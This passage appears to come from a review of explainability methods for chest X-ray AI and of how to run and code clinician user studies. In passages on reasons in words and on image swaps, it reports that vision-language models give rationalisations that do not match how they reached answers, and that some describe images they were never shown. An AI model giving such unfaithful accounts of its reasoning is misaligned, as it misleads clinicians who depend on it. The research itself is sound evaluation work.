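In one case the generator added a pacemaker. Atad and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease, which would be a shortcut like the use of chest drains in pneumothorax models. They may be right, but the generator learned from the same hospital's X-rays, where people with enlarged hearts probably have pacemakers more often, so it could have added one just to make the image look typical of those patients. To find out, someone would have to add only a pacemaker to a normal X-ray and see whether the classifier's score changed.

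Counterfactual images are faithful in the narrow sense that the classifier gives a different answer for the altered image. They don't establish what produced the original answer. Erasing either the patch from the man's lung or the "portable" marker in the corner might change "pneumonia" to "healthy", but the physician sees only the change that the software found. Atad and colleagues had radiologists check whether the expected signs of disease appeared in altered copies of ten healthy X-rays per disease. This tested clinical realism, but only a reader study could show whether such images teach clinicians how a classifier behaves.

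### Similar patients and prototypes

Software can also explain a result with examples. The simplest method is to search a collection for the X-rays most similar to the new one, often by comparing the features that the network computed for each, and display them. A prototype model learns a set of representative images or image regions for each finding during training, and scores a new X-ray by its similarity to them. Its explanations take the form "this region resembles that one, which comes from a patient with pneumonia".

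The two can look the same on a screen, but they describe different kinds of model. A prototype model reaches its result by comparison, whereas with an ordinary classifier the search takes place after the model has produced its probability. A physician who sees three old pneumonia X-rays beside the man's could easily conclude that the AI diagnosed him by comparing his X-ray with them. Two of CheXplain's users made the same kind of mistake about earlier X-rays.

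Even with a prototype model, the clinician has to guess which similarity led the model to match two images. She sees a similar patch, but the model may have matched the images because both came from a portable machine. Durak and colleagues advise clinicians to ask how the developers built and validated the prototypes, and whether any retrieved cases represent the relevant patient population.

### Reasons in words

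Text is the form closest to how radiologists explain findings, and also the easiest to produce without reflecting how the model made its prediction. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) describes the usual method. A classifier processes the X-ray, then a language model uses the image features, the predictions and the name of one finding to write a sentence explaining that finding. The language model learns to do this from sentences that radiologists wrote. The main dataset for chest X-rays, MIMIC-NLE, pairs about 38,000 images with explanations that a program extracted from reports. Around 77% of the explanations mention a lung opacity, so a language model that always mentioned one would usually sound right.

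This method works worst when the classifier is wrong. If the classifier labels an old scar as pneumonia, the training data contains no accurate explanation of that error, because the radiologists were explaining their own diagnoses. The language model will tend to write what a radiologist would have written if the patient had pneumonia. Rio-Torto and colleagues conclude that such explanations are plausible but reflect the annotators' reasoning rather than the classifier's.

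The WeNLEX system ties its written explanations to the classifier. During training, another network turns each explanation into a synthetic X-ray, which the classifier then processes. Training rewards explanations whose synthetic X-rays produce internal features and a prediction similar to those of the original X-ray. A small set of clinicians' explanations, as few as five per diagnosis, keeps the wording natural.

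This improves on copying radiologists, but an explanation can be enough to recreate a result without identifying its cause. "Opacity at the right base" could produce a synthetic X-ray that the classifier also calls pneumonia, even if the "portable" marker had produced the original 80%. Comparing internal features should catch some of these cases, but it isn't guaranteed to catch them all.

Vision-language models write their reasons and their answer in the same output, so a reader may take the reasons for a record of how the model reached the answer. Durak and colleagues warn that they may instead be a rationalisation, which sounds believable but does not describe how the model reached its answer. There is evidence for this concern. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a test on clinical image quizzes in which more than a third of the correct answers from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model,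 came with a flawed rationale, most often because of an error in interpreting the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), cite work in which leading models described images they had not been given.

A model's step-by-step reasoning can influence its answers, as CheXOne's does. Developers have to test for this in each model, because the text reads just as well when the reasoning has no influence.

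### Randomising the model's weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using convolutional networks that included one trained on photographs. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and remade the heatmaps after each step. In a companion test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

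Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce much finer detail, failed. Their heatmaps did not change when the model's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. A doctor choosing by eye might well have preferred these heatmaps because they were sharper.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the weight test using chest X-rays and convolutional networks for pneumothorax and pneumonia. A method passed if randomising the network's weights changed its heatmap at least as much as the heatmaps of two unrelated patients differ from each other. XRAI's heatmaps matched the radiologists' markings best, but the method failed on both datasets because its heatmaps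 did not depend enough on what the network had learned.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed this time, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. The images and pass mark were different, which may explain the conflict. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites later work in which Guided Backpropagation passed a revised version of the test, and which argues that the outcome depends on the data. A team should therefore run the test on its own classifier and images instead of relying on a published list of methods that pass.

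The test is a minimal check of faithfulness. A method that fails is not explaining the model, but one that passes may still not identify the regions that affected its output, because passing shows only that the method depends on the model's weights in some way.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

A more popular check is whether heatmaps point to the places where radiologists see disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) applied seven heatmap methods to convolutional networks trained on CheXpert. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to give a human standard. One measure was the hit rate, how often the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the outline.

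Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% worse than the radiologists'. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The network was excellent at telling whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker (AUROC of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the heatmap's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

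Saporta and colleagues point out that a heatmap can miss either because it misrepresents a network that uses the right part of the image or because it accurately shows that the network relies on something else. The hit rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a low one doesn't prove that the heatmaps are bad. For example, a perfectly faithful heatmap of a classifier that relies on the "portable" marker would score zero.

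A good score doesn't show that a heatmap reflects the model either. Arun and colleagues averaged all the boxes that radiologists had drawn around pneumonia in the training and validation images, and used that one average picture as the "heatmap" for every patient. It scored 0.465 out of a possible 1, higher than seven of the eight real heatmap methods, because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the chest. The picture was made without a classifier, so it can't explain how a classifier reached its result.

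Comparing an explanation with radiologists' outlines therefore tests only whether it agrees with experts. That is worth knowing if the aim is to show a doctor where to look, but for that purpose Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained on radiologists' outlines or boxes. The one they trained to find pneumonia scored 0.596. If such a network runs beside a separate classifier, its box shows where the disease probably is but not why the classifier gave 80%.

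*MedicalPatchNet* is a newer classifier that works on patches of the X-ray and is meant to be self-explanatory. Its developers also used radiologists' outlines to compare its maps with Grad-CAM's. For a design like this, the way the model calculates its result is a stronger argument that the maps are faithful, and a high score against the outlines adds little to that argument.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a sensible-looking heatmap indicates a correct result, using a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). They trained both models on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For every positive result, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest, adjusting for the chest's size in the image.

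At the training hospital, this measure was no better than chance at telling DenseNet-121's correct positives from its false ones (an AUROC of 0.484). The network's own confidence did better, at 0.646. On the Vietnamese X-rays, heatmaps that concentrated on the chest were associated with correct results (0.618), but at the training hospital the association was slightly reversed after accounting for confidence. As a result, a warning system that the team had tuned at the training hospital performed worse in Vietnam when it included the heatmap. Adding heatmaps to confidence-based measures improved error detection by no more than 0.011 at any site.

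The measure is crude, since a heatmap over the wrong lung counts as being on the chest. A radiologist might notice more, but the study included no human readers. Still, a heatmap centred on the chest is not enough to show that a result is correct, because the heatmaps for false positives were usually centred there just as neatly as those for correct results.

### Hiding part of the X-ray, or swapping it

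The most direct way to find out what a result depends on is to change the input. A team can cover the region that an explanation highlights, run the model again and see whether the output falls. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs and called Grad-CAM more faithful than other methods because its maps agreed better with the effects of covering patches. The agreement was still rather loose, with a rank correlation of 0.254.

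X-rays of lungs don't normally contain black rectangles, so covering a region with one may change a model's output because of the rectangle itself and not because of what it hides. To control for this, Lotfinia and colleagues also covered an equal area elsewhere. For MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical vision-language model, covering the region that radiologists had marked changed 33.5% of its correct answers. Covering a far corner changed 5.6%, and covering a comparable place in the chest, usually the mirror position, changed 15.3%. Using only the corner as a control would have overestimated how much the marked region mattered.

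An image-only classifier in the same audit was more accurate than the vision-language models, yet covering the marked region changed just 6.3% of its correct answers. The team covered only one region even when an X-ray had several, but the figure was still only 7.4% among X-rays with a single marked region. The classifier must have got much of its evidence from outside that region. A heatmap highlighting the region would have looked right to radiologists but misled them about what the classifier used.

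Swapping the whole X-ray tests whether the image affects a model's answers at all. Lotfinia and colleagues did this twice for each question, once with an X-ray that had the same correct answer and once with one that had the opposite answer. The first swap shows how often a model changes its answer when it should not, which is needed to interpret the second. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the right answer reversed and 14% when it stayed the same, so its answers were unsteady and did not follow the disease.

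Three vision-language models used the image to some extent. They kept 74% to 78% of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the same label, and 46% to 52% when the replacement had the opposite label. Most of the systems that used the image almost never changed their answer about atelectasis, but all of them changed at least two thirds of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus).

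Many of the vision-language models' unchanged answers after the opposite-label swap are probably ordinary misreadings, so they don't show that the models ignored the image half the time. The image-only classifier, which has no question text to rely on, also kept about 40% of its correct answers after the swap. Either it misread the new X-rays or the labels were wrong. The swap does show that a correct answer from one of these vision-language models is weak evidence that the model detected the disease.

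Restrepo and colleagues found that text influenced the models much more when they also received written information about the patient. They asked the models to classify 1,000 cases as normal or abnormal, with half in each group. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the team replaced the text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18%, but when they replaced the X-ray instead, it was still 82%. GPT-5 was also right 83% of the time with the text alone, compared with 67% with the X-ray alone. Gemini 3 Pro's results were almost identical. Medical training did not solve the problem, since the accuracy of the medical model MedGemma fell from 76% to 28% with the wrong text.

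GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer their makers' newest models, but the strongest models in the study were among the most easily misled, so the result gives no reason to expect that a more capable model would automatically weigh the text and the image better. The text usually contained the answer, so relying on it was reasonable except when it had been tampered with. A radiologist would presumably have noticed that the text and the image disagreed.

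A heatmap or a paragraph about the lungs would have misdescribed most of these results, because the written record determined them. The correct mental model also differs from the one for a CheXpert-style classifier. A physician who believes that the AI took the patient's history into account is wrong about the classifier but may be right about the vision-language model, in which case errors in the record become a concern. Even irrelevant records can reduce accuracy. Adding five unrelated reports, on subjects such as a knee X-ray, lowered the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, from 79% to 66%, although GPT-5 lost only two points.

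### When people made the explanations

All these checks require a model. In many user studies, a person wrote or drew the explanations, so there was no model to check. CheXplain's team prepared much of its content by hand, and Yildirim and colleagues showed clinicians mock-ups with no model output.

Besides costing less, this approach lets researchers make every explanation clinically correct and vary one thing at a time. Such a study can show whether doctors read a box faster than a paragraph, which they prefer, or whether a wrong explanation leads them to a wrong diagnosis, but it cannot show that they understood a model.

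Suppose a radiologist outlines the patch on the man's X-ray, and the researchers show a physician the outline as the reason for the AI's 80%. When they ask her what the AI relied on, she says "the patch at the right base", and they mark her correct. Her answer shows only that she understood the radiologist's drawing. If a real classifier produced the 80% mainly from the "portable" marker, her answer is false, and the researchers have scored a misunderstanding as correct.

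Software trained on radiologists' sentences can cause the same problem, because its text is still based on what people wrote about the disease. The problem is harder to notice because a computer generated the text. To test whether clinicians understand a real model, researchers have to determine the correct answers to their questions by testing the model itself, for instance by covering the marker on the X-ray and running the model on the image again.

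## Observing clinicians remotely as they explain the AI's result

Once a tool works, researchers can watch clinicians use it and ask them why they think the AI gave its result. The answers depend partly on how the researchers run the session. A clinician may repeat what the interviewer has just shown her, or study the X-ray more carefully than she would at work because the interviewer keeps asking her questions.

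### How the CheXplain sessions ran

Xie and colleagues tested their finished prototype with four physicians and two medical students. Each participant joined a Zoom call, opened the tool in their own browser and shared their screen, while the researchers watched and recorded. The session had five steps:

1. The interviewer briefly introduced the use of AI in medical imaging.
2. The participant saw a randomly chosen patient's X-ray with the AI's labels but no explanation, and described why they thought the AI had reached those results. The researchers asked for answers that were as succinct and accurate as possible.
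3. The interviewer guided the participant through CheXplain's eight features, using the same patient. The participant thought aloud, and the interviewer asked whether and how each feature helped them understand the AI's results.
4. The participant answered the question from step 2 again.
5. The participant summed up how CheXplain had changed their understanding of the AI, and said whether and how such a tool could fit into their work.

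Participants also rated the helpfulness of each feature from 1 to 5. Image comparisons scored highest, and participants' comments help explain why. One said that X-rays with different probabilities showed which findings were more likely. Another compared a region with a normal one to judge how similar they were. A paediatrician objected that the same finding can look very different between patients, so there may be no common visual feature to spot.

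Participants disagreed about the features that linked regions, observations and impressions. They liked the marks on the image because they showed where the AI had looked. They often found the impressions less helpful, and one medical student thought diagnosis was more complicated than the tool made it seem. Most participants liked the idea of showing a disease's prevalence, but they thought that explaining clinical factors as well as radiological ones was too ambitious, and they worried that important factors were missing.

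The participants thought the inquiry box and the urgent mode saved time but did little to help them understand the AI. They also wanted different things from urgent mode. One student wanted to see the important observations faster, the other still wanted to see everything, and a paediatrician preferred to decide for themselves what was urgent.

The inquiry box may have misled one participant, who praised the filters for bringing up observations "that AI thinks are more likely to be related to my input questions". The network never received the question, so it could not have made that judgement. A helpfulness score alone would not have revealed this mistake, which is a good reason to have participants talk as well as give ratings.

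### A staged reading of PET-CT scans

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ran a more controlled session using PET-CT, which combines a CT scan with a map of where a radioactive tracer has collected in the body. Ten radiologists from eight UK institutions used it to stage lung cancer, which means classifying the tumour, its spread to lymph nodes and its spread elsewhere. They took part over Microsoft Teams, and the interviewer controlled when the AI material appeared in the diagnostic software. The team derived the advice and explanations from real radiology reports rather than a working AI, and a consultant radiologist checked them.

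For each patient, the radiologist first recorded a stage and a confidence score, and could revise both after seeing the AI's advice and again after seeing the explanation. Each radiologist staged three patients, one with each type of explanation: a heatmap, a plot of the general concepts the AI had supposedly learned, and a decision tree setting out its staging rules. For each radiologist, the team had altered one of the AI's recommendations to create a disagreement.

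After each patient, the radiologists gave ratings and an interview. The team later coded the interviews with help from a language model. The radiologists said they were more likely to adopt a system with any of the three types of explanation than one without explanations. The median ratings were 5 out of 5 for heatmaps, 4.5 for concept plots and 4 for decision trees, where 3 meant no difference. Six of the ten radiologists ranked heatmaps first. But in about 30 readings, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation.

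This doesn't show that the explanations failed, because an explanation of correct advice often shouldn't change anything. Baskerville and colleagues also suggest that radiologists could often tell from the advice alone which lesions the AI had detected. But wanting to adopt a system is different from using its explanations to reach a decision, and the staged procedure revealed the difference. If the advice and explanation had appeared together, nobody could have told which had changed a radiologist's mind.

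The study's ratings of usefulness are weaker evidence. The team tested only whether the ratings were higher than 1, the lowest possible score, so no rating could count against the explanations. Participants also tended to blame an explanation for faults in the AI's logic. For example, radiologists criticised the concept plots when these revealed that the supposed AI used an oversimplified rule about distance from the main tumour, although explanations are meant to expose such rules.

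CheXplain's participants saw the AI's labels from the start, so there is no record of how they would have read the X-ray without them. Starting with an unaided reading also seems closer to practice. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who use chest X-ray AI every day. Several said they look at the X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis before consulting the AI, then go back to the X-ray.

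### Wording the question

Xie and colleagues asked participants why the AI arrived at its result. The question is open and doesn't hint at an answer, but it is ambiguous. A physician looking at "pneumonia, 80%" might answer "because there's a patch at the right base". She could be giving her own reason for suspecting pneumonia or saying what she thinks the classifier used, so the interviewer has to ask which she means. Asking for succinct answers makes the ambiguity worse, because participants may leave out the beliefs the researchers most want to hear.

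Many studies ask participants to judge their own understanding instead. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects examples, such as "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment for Cardiomegaly". Agreement with that statement shows that participants feel they understand the system. Another question in the review tests their understanding by asking which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis, which has a correct answer.

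An even more neutral prompt can bring out beliefs that researchers hadn't thought to ask about. For *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (2023), Anjara, Janik and colleagues showed ten oncologists a model that predicted lung cancer relapse from patient records. They showed the risk score first, then added an explanation listing similar patients. Both times they asked, "Can you tell me what you are thinking?" One oncologist wondered whether the AI had compared the patient with only the two people on the screen or with a larger group. Seven of the ten said the explanation confused or misled them.

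Observers still need to ask specific questions, because a clinician may never mention whether she thinks the AI saw last year's X-ray. But asking "Did the AI use earlier images?" suggests that it might have, so such questions should come after the clinician's last open-ended explanation.

### Thinking aloud while reading an X-ray

In think-aloud, participants say what goes through their minds as they work, without stopping to explain or justify it. Researchers give them the standard instruction to act as if they were alone and speaking to themselves, which Helle (2017) quotes in *Prospects and Pitfalls in Combining Eye-Tracking Data and Verbal Reports*. The researcher speaks only to remind them to keep talking. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the researcher could step in only after about ten seconds of silence under the protocol.

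People need practice at reporting their thoughts. Anjara and colleagues had the oncologists practice by saying what they had thought when choosing their shoes that morning. They wanted statements such as "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes." They did not want an explanation of why brown shoes had been the better choice, because that would analyze the thought instead of reporting it.

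The distinction between thinking aloud and explaining matters because explaining can improve performance. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, found that people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better on tasks than people who worked in silence. Just thinking aloud had no measurable effect on performance. Both procedures tended to make tasks take longer.

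CheXplain's third step combined use of the tool with an interview in which participants had to say how each of eight features helped them understand the AI. Answering these questions probably made them think harder about the AI than they would when using the tool alone, so some of any improvement in their understanding could have come from the interview.

The evidence on whether thinking aloud changes how people read X-rays is thin and mixed. Helle describes an experiment in which seven people searched 30 chest X-rays for nodules (small round spots), once silently and once thinking aloud. They performed equally well both times, but were slower and less confident when they spoke. Readers normally miss more of the real abnormalities on an X-ray if someone adds an artificial one, but in another experiment this did not happen when they thought aloud. Helle suspects this was because the instructions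 told readers to point at what they were looking at and name it.

Even a brief instruction can change how someone reads an X-ray. In *Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial backgrounds* (1999), Kundel, Nodine and Toto found that prompting readers to look for nodules made them look at likely places early and be less strict about what counted as a nodule. The readers found more real nodules but also reported more false ones. An interviewer who says "look at the area the AI has marked" could have the same effect.

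Helle advises against asking for explanations during a task and recommends asking immediately afterwards if the task takes less than ten seconds. For longer tasks, researchers can play back a participant's eye movements to help them remember. A recording of the shared screen might also help, although it would show cursor movements rather than eye movements.

### A tour or free use

A guided tour lets a team collect opinions on every feature in one call. Xie and colleagues wanted feedback on all eight features, and a participant exploring alone might never have opened the prevalence panel. Letting clinicians use the system freely shows which features they choose and what they conclude without help.

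The tour gives participants an answer to the question that follows it. The interviewer shows the participant normal and abnormal images, asks how comparing them helps her understand the AI, and then asks how the AI reached its result. Before the tour, five of the six participants could not say how it did, and afterwards all six said that it had compared images. They could have given that answer without learning anything about the classifier. It would be better to let participants use the system freely, ask them again how the AI reached its result, and only then give the tour and collect the ratings.

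Some improvement is also likely without explanations, because by step 4 participants had spent longer with the X-ray and had already tried to answer the question once. To measure this effect, a comparison group can spend the same time with the same X-ray and labels, but without explanations, and then answer the question again. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024) similarly compared radiologists who received explainable AI output for lung nodules on CT scans with others who received output without reasons. One of its hypotheses was that explanations would improve radiologists' mental models.

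A comparison group roughly doubles the number of clinicians a study needs, and Xie and colleagues managed to recruit only six. They would have learned little from comparing two groups of three. Researchers can still use a study that small to learn which parts of their tool confuse people, but they shouldn't claim that the explanations caused an improvement.

### Which cases to show, and when to ask again

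Interviews that don't use a case are easy to arrange but produce general statements. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong showed their participants no X-ray or AI output. One radiologist said that doctors need to know only "where the answers come from", but the interview couldn't show whether she knew this herself. If she had been given a case, she would have had to explain where a particular answer came from.

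Showing each participant a single case leaves time for a detailed conversation. Choosing the case at random, as Xie and colleagues did, prevents a team from picking one that makes its tool look good. But participants may then see different patients, and their answers may differ for that reason alone. Anjara and colleagues showed everyone the same two patients, one straightforward and one complex. The complex case was useful because it led an oncologist to object that the supposedly similar patient had received a different type of treatment and surgery.

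When a study includes many cases, researchers can measure clinicians' decisions but have little time to hear them explained. In the survey for *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors viewed 20 chest X-rays in random order. For each one, they said whether they saw a pneumothorax and then, once the AI's marks appeared, whether they would order a CT scan. One possible answer to the second question was "the AI made me drop the CT". Doctors who choose it have to judge the AI's influence on them, which is less reliable than comparing their decisions before and after they see its marks.

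At least one of the AI's results should be wrong, so that the study can test whether an explanation helps clinicians notice an error. The correct results show how they ordinarily use the tool. The test is realistic, since half of the 33 physicians whom Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* trusted false AI diagnoses. Baskerville and colleagues invented their errors, which guaranteed that every radiologist saw one. For a study of understanding, a real mistake by the classifier is better, because a researcher who invents an error also has to invent the AI's reasons. If the classifier labels an old scar as pneumonia, its heatmap is evidence of what went wrong.

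Researchers also have to decide whether to ask for the second account on the same X-ray. Reusing the X-ray keeps the difficulty constant, but the clinician will already be familiar with it. Myronenko and colleagues had two radiologists report ten chest X-rays, first without AI, then with labels, then with the model's full reasoning and a draft report. Reporting an abnormal case took about 5.5 minutes without AI and 2.5 minutes in the last round. But by then the radiologists had already read each X-ray twice, with only a short distraction between rounds, so familiarity probably accounts for some of the time saved.

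Asking a physician about both the X-ray that was explained and a new one is useful because each tests a different kind of understanding. If she says of the first patient that the classifier responded to the base of the right lung, she has understood a local explanation. If she then sees a second patient's X-ray with only the classifier's label, and says that the classifier used only today's image, she has learned something that applies to every patient. Half the participants should start with each X-ray, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for learning.

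### Answers that please the interviewer

People tend to favour whatever they think the interviewer wants them to favour. In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an interviewer showed men in Bangalore the same video on two identical phones and said that one phone used her new player. Participants were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer that phone, and five times more likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. Auto rickshaw drivers preferred the foreign interviewer's video even after the researchers had made it obviously worse. The same bias could affect physicians, though they may feel less need to please a computer scientist.

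Labelling a product "new" can be enough to change people's opinion of it. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (2026), Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock gave 48 people pairs of identical mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots, and labelled one of each pair "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new". The label had smaller effects on performance, which is a reason to give more weight to what clinicians do with a tool than to how they rate it.

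CheXplain's sessions were open to both biases. Participants went from a plain screen to a much richer one while the researchers watched. At the end, the researchers asked how CheXplain had changed participants' understanding, wording that assumed it had. In the PET-CT study, all ten participating radiologists are also authors of the paper, and their stake in the result could easily have influenced whether they said they would adopt the system. Anjara and colleagues, by contrast, excluded the data from an oncologist who had helped to develop their model.

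Dell and colleagues point out that researchers cannot eliminate this problem, because participants will guess what a study is for. Researchers can reduce it by using an interviewer who didn't build the tool, and by asking what the clinician would do for the patient before asking what she thinks of the software.

### A home screen and a reading room

Remote sessions make it much easier to reach busy specialists. Baskerville and colleagues could include eight institutions, and Anjara and colleagues' think-aloud sessions lasted only 13 to 18 minutes. Screen sharing also gives researchers a record of everything the participant opens.

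But a laptop at home may show an X-ray less clearly than a diagnostic workstation. For *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, doctors read the original images on high-resolution displays designed for medical images, whereas CheXplain's participants saw the X-rays in their own browsers. If the faint patch on the 70-year-old man's X-ray doesn't show up on a physician's laptop, she may say that the AI found something she couldn't see. The researchers would record this as a remark about the AI, even though her screen was the cause. They can guard against this by choosing clearly visible findings and checking that she can see them before the AI's result appears.

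Researchers on a call also miss most of the working day, including the interruptions and the kind of discussion between colleagues that the Norwegian team learned from on site. Remote sessions are good enough for finding out what clinicians believe about a classifier, but researchers have to be on site to see whether clinicians would open an explanation at all during a busy shift.

### A model script

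This script is for an X-ray classifier with a heatmap. It takes about 45 minutes and uses three X-rays. The classifier's real results are correct for the first two and wrong for the third. Half the clinicians see the first two in reverse order. A comparison group sees no explanations until step 9.

1. Introduce the session. "I didn't build this software. I'd like to know what you make of it, and it's fine to say you don't know."
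2. Have the clinician practise thinking aloud about an everyday choice.
3. Show the first X-ray without AI. "What do you see, and what would you do next?"
4. Add the label and probability. "Why do you think the AI gave this result? Please tell me which parts you know and which you're guessing."
5. Turn on the heatmap and let the clinician explore for ten minutes while thinking aloud. After ten seconds of silence, say only "Please keep talking." The comparison group spends the ten minutes with the X-ray and label.
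6. Repeat the question from step 4 word for word.
7. Show the second X-ray with its label only, and ask the question again. Then ask, "What information did the AI have about this patient?" and "When would you expect it to be wrong?"
8. Show the third X-ray, first without AI, then with the wrong label, then with the heatmap. Each time, ask what the clinician would do next. The comparison group stops at the label.
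9. Show any features the clinician hasn't opened, and collect ratings.
10. Say which result was wrong, and correct any false beliefs about the AI that came up, so that the clinician doesn't take them back to work.

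## Coding clinicians' accounts and judging whether understanding improved

By the end of a session, researchers have a recording of a physician explaining, at least twice, why she thinks the AI gave its result. To find out whether her understanding improved, they have to put her explanations into a form they can compare. Most do this by coding, which means attaching short labels (codes) to passages of the transcript. CheXplain's developers coded their six transcripts and concluded that participants described the AI more accurately after using the tool. Their paper contains evidence against this conclusion, which a different way of coding would have revealed.

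### Splitting an account into claims

Suppose the physician who treated the 70-year-old man has just used a tool with a heatmap, and gives this account of the AI's result:

"It's learned from loads of X-rays that radiologists had reported. It picked up the patch at the right base, it checked that against last year's film, and it's 80% sure he's got pneumonia."

Splitting the answer into claims that could each be true or false on their own is better than giving the whole answer one code. A single code would probably be something like "detailed explanation", which hides that half the answer is wrong. The answer contains four claims: the AI learned from reported X-rays, it responded to the patch, it used last year's X-ray, and the 80% is the chance that the man has pneumonia.

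In *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) call the piece of text that receives a code the unit of analysis. Its boundaries often aren't obvious. In one of their examples, someone objects that an action is unfair "and you could get in trouble for that", giving two different reasons in one sentence. Where splitting takes judgement, they advise checking that two people split the text the same way before checking that they code it the same way. This is especially important for claims about an AI, because any score that divides by the number of claims will change if one person finds four claims and another finds six.

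Transcripts also need checking against the recording. If the transcription software misses the "didn't" in "It didn't look at the old film", coders will record a clinician's correct belief as a false one.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook lists the codes with definitions and examples, so that two people can apply them in the same way. Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend stating what each code excludes as well as what it includes. For accounts of an X-ray classifier, part of a codebook might look like this:

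| Code | The speaker says that | Leave out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier images | The AI used the patient's previous X-rays | Comparisons the speaker made herself | "It checked last year's film" |
| Other patients' images | The AI compared this X-ray with stored ones to get its result | Learning from X-rays during training | "It lined him up with normal ones" |
| Training | The AI learned from examples | General remarks that AI is "smart" | "It's learned from loads of X-rays" |
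| Location | The AI responded to a particular place | Descriptions of what the speaker sees there | "It picked up the patch" |
| No account | She can't explain the result | Doubts followed by a reason | "No idea, honestly" |

Much of the difficulty is in the third column. A physician who says "compared with last year, this is new" may be describing her own reading of the X-ray, and a coder who misses this will record a misconception the physician doesn't have.

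In deductive coding, researchers write codes before reading the transcripts, based on what they already know or want to test. In inductive coding, they read the transcripts first and write codes for what people said. A deductive codebook for this classifier would include the belief about earlier images, because designers know that the tool displays them. In Anjara and colleagues' study, an oncologist wondered whether the AI had compared the patient with only the two people on the screen, and a deductive codebook would probably have had no code for that. Most teams would do well to start with a deductive list and add to it as they read. A team with six transcripts can read them all before settling the codes.

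Published studies rarely show how researchers coded open-ended material. Conry-Murray and colleagues examined 956 articles from four psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded such material. Only 72 of the 200 provided a codebook, and only 46 of those codebooks had enough detail. Without a detailed codebook, a reader who sees that "five participants mentioned comparison" can't tell what counted as a mention.

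### Three kinds of thematic analysis

Many interview studies describe their method as thematic analysis, which covers several ways of finding patterns of meaning across a set of transcripts. Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, distinguish three kinds, including "coding reliability" and "codebook" analysis. In coding reliability analysis, several people apply a fixed codebook independently and measure how often they agree. In codebook analysis, a team also works from a structured list of codes, but can revise it and doesn't usually measure agreement. The codebook approach suits applied projects with a deadline and several researchers sharing the work.

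Braun and Clarke's own method is the third kind, reflexive thematic analysis, which uses no codebook. The researcher gets to know the material, codes it, generates initial themes, reviews them, defines and names them, and writes the report, often going back to an earlier phase. The researcher develops the themes through this work instead of deciding them in advance.

They define a theme as a pattern of shared meaning around a central idea, and complain that researchers often report topics instead. "What the AI looked at" is a topic, since participants can say opposite things about it. "The AI reads an X-ray the way a colleague would" could be a theme. It might connect remarks about comparing images with remarks about trust, and it would suggest that physicians assume the AI checked last year's X-ray because a careful colleague would have. Counting codes shows how many people hold that belief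 but is unlikely to explain why they hold it.

### Agreement as a number or a discussion

Researchers disagree about whether coders should have to use a statistic to show that they agree. Supporters want evidence that the codes don't depend on who applied them. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that measuring agreement makes an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, add that a second coder can guard against researchers finding what they hoped to find. They see a strong argument for a statistic whenever the findings depend on counts.

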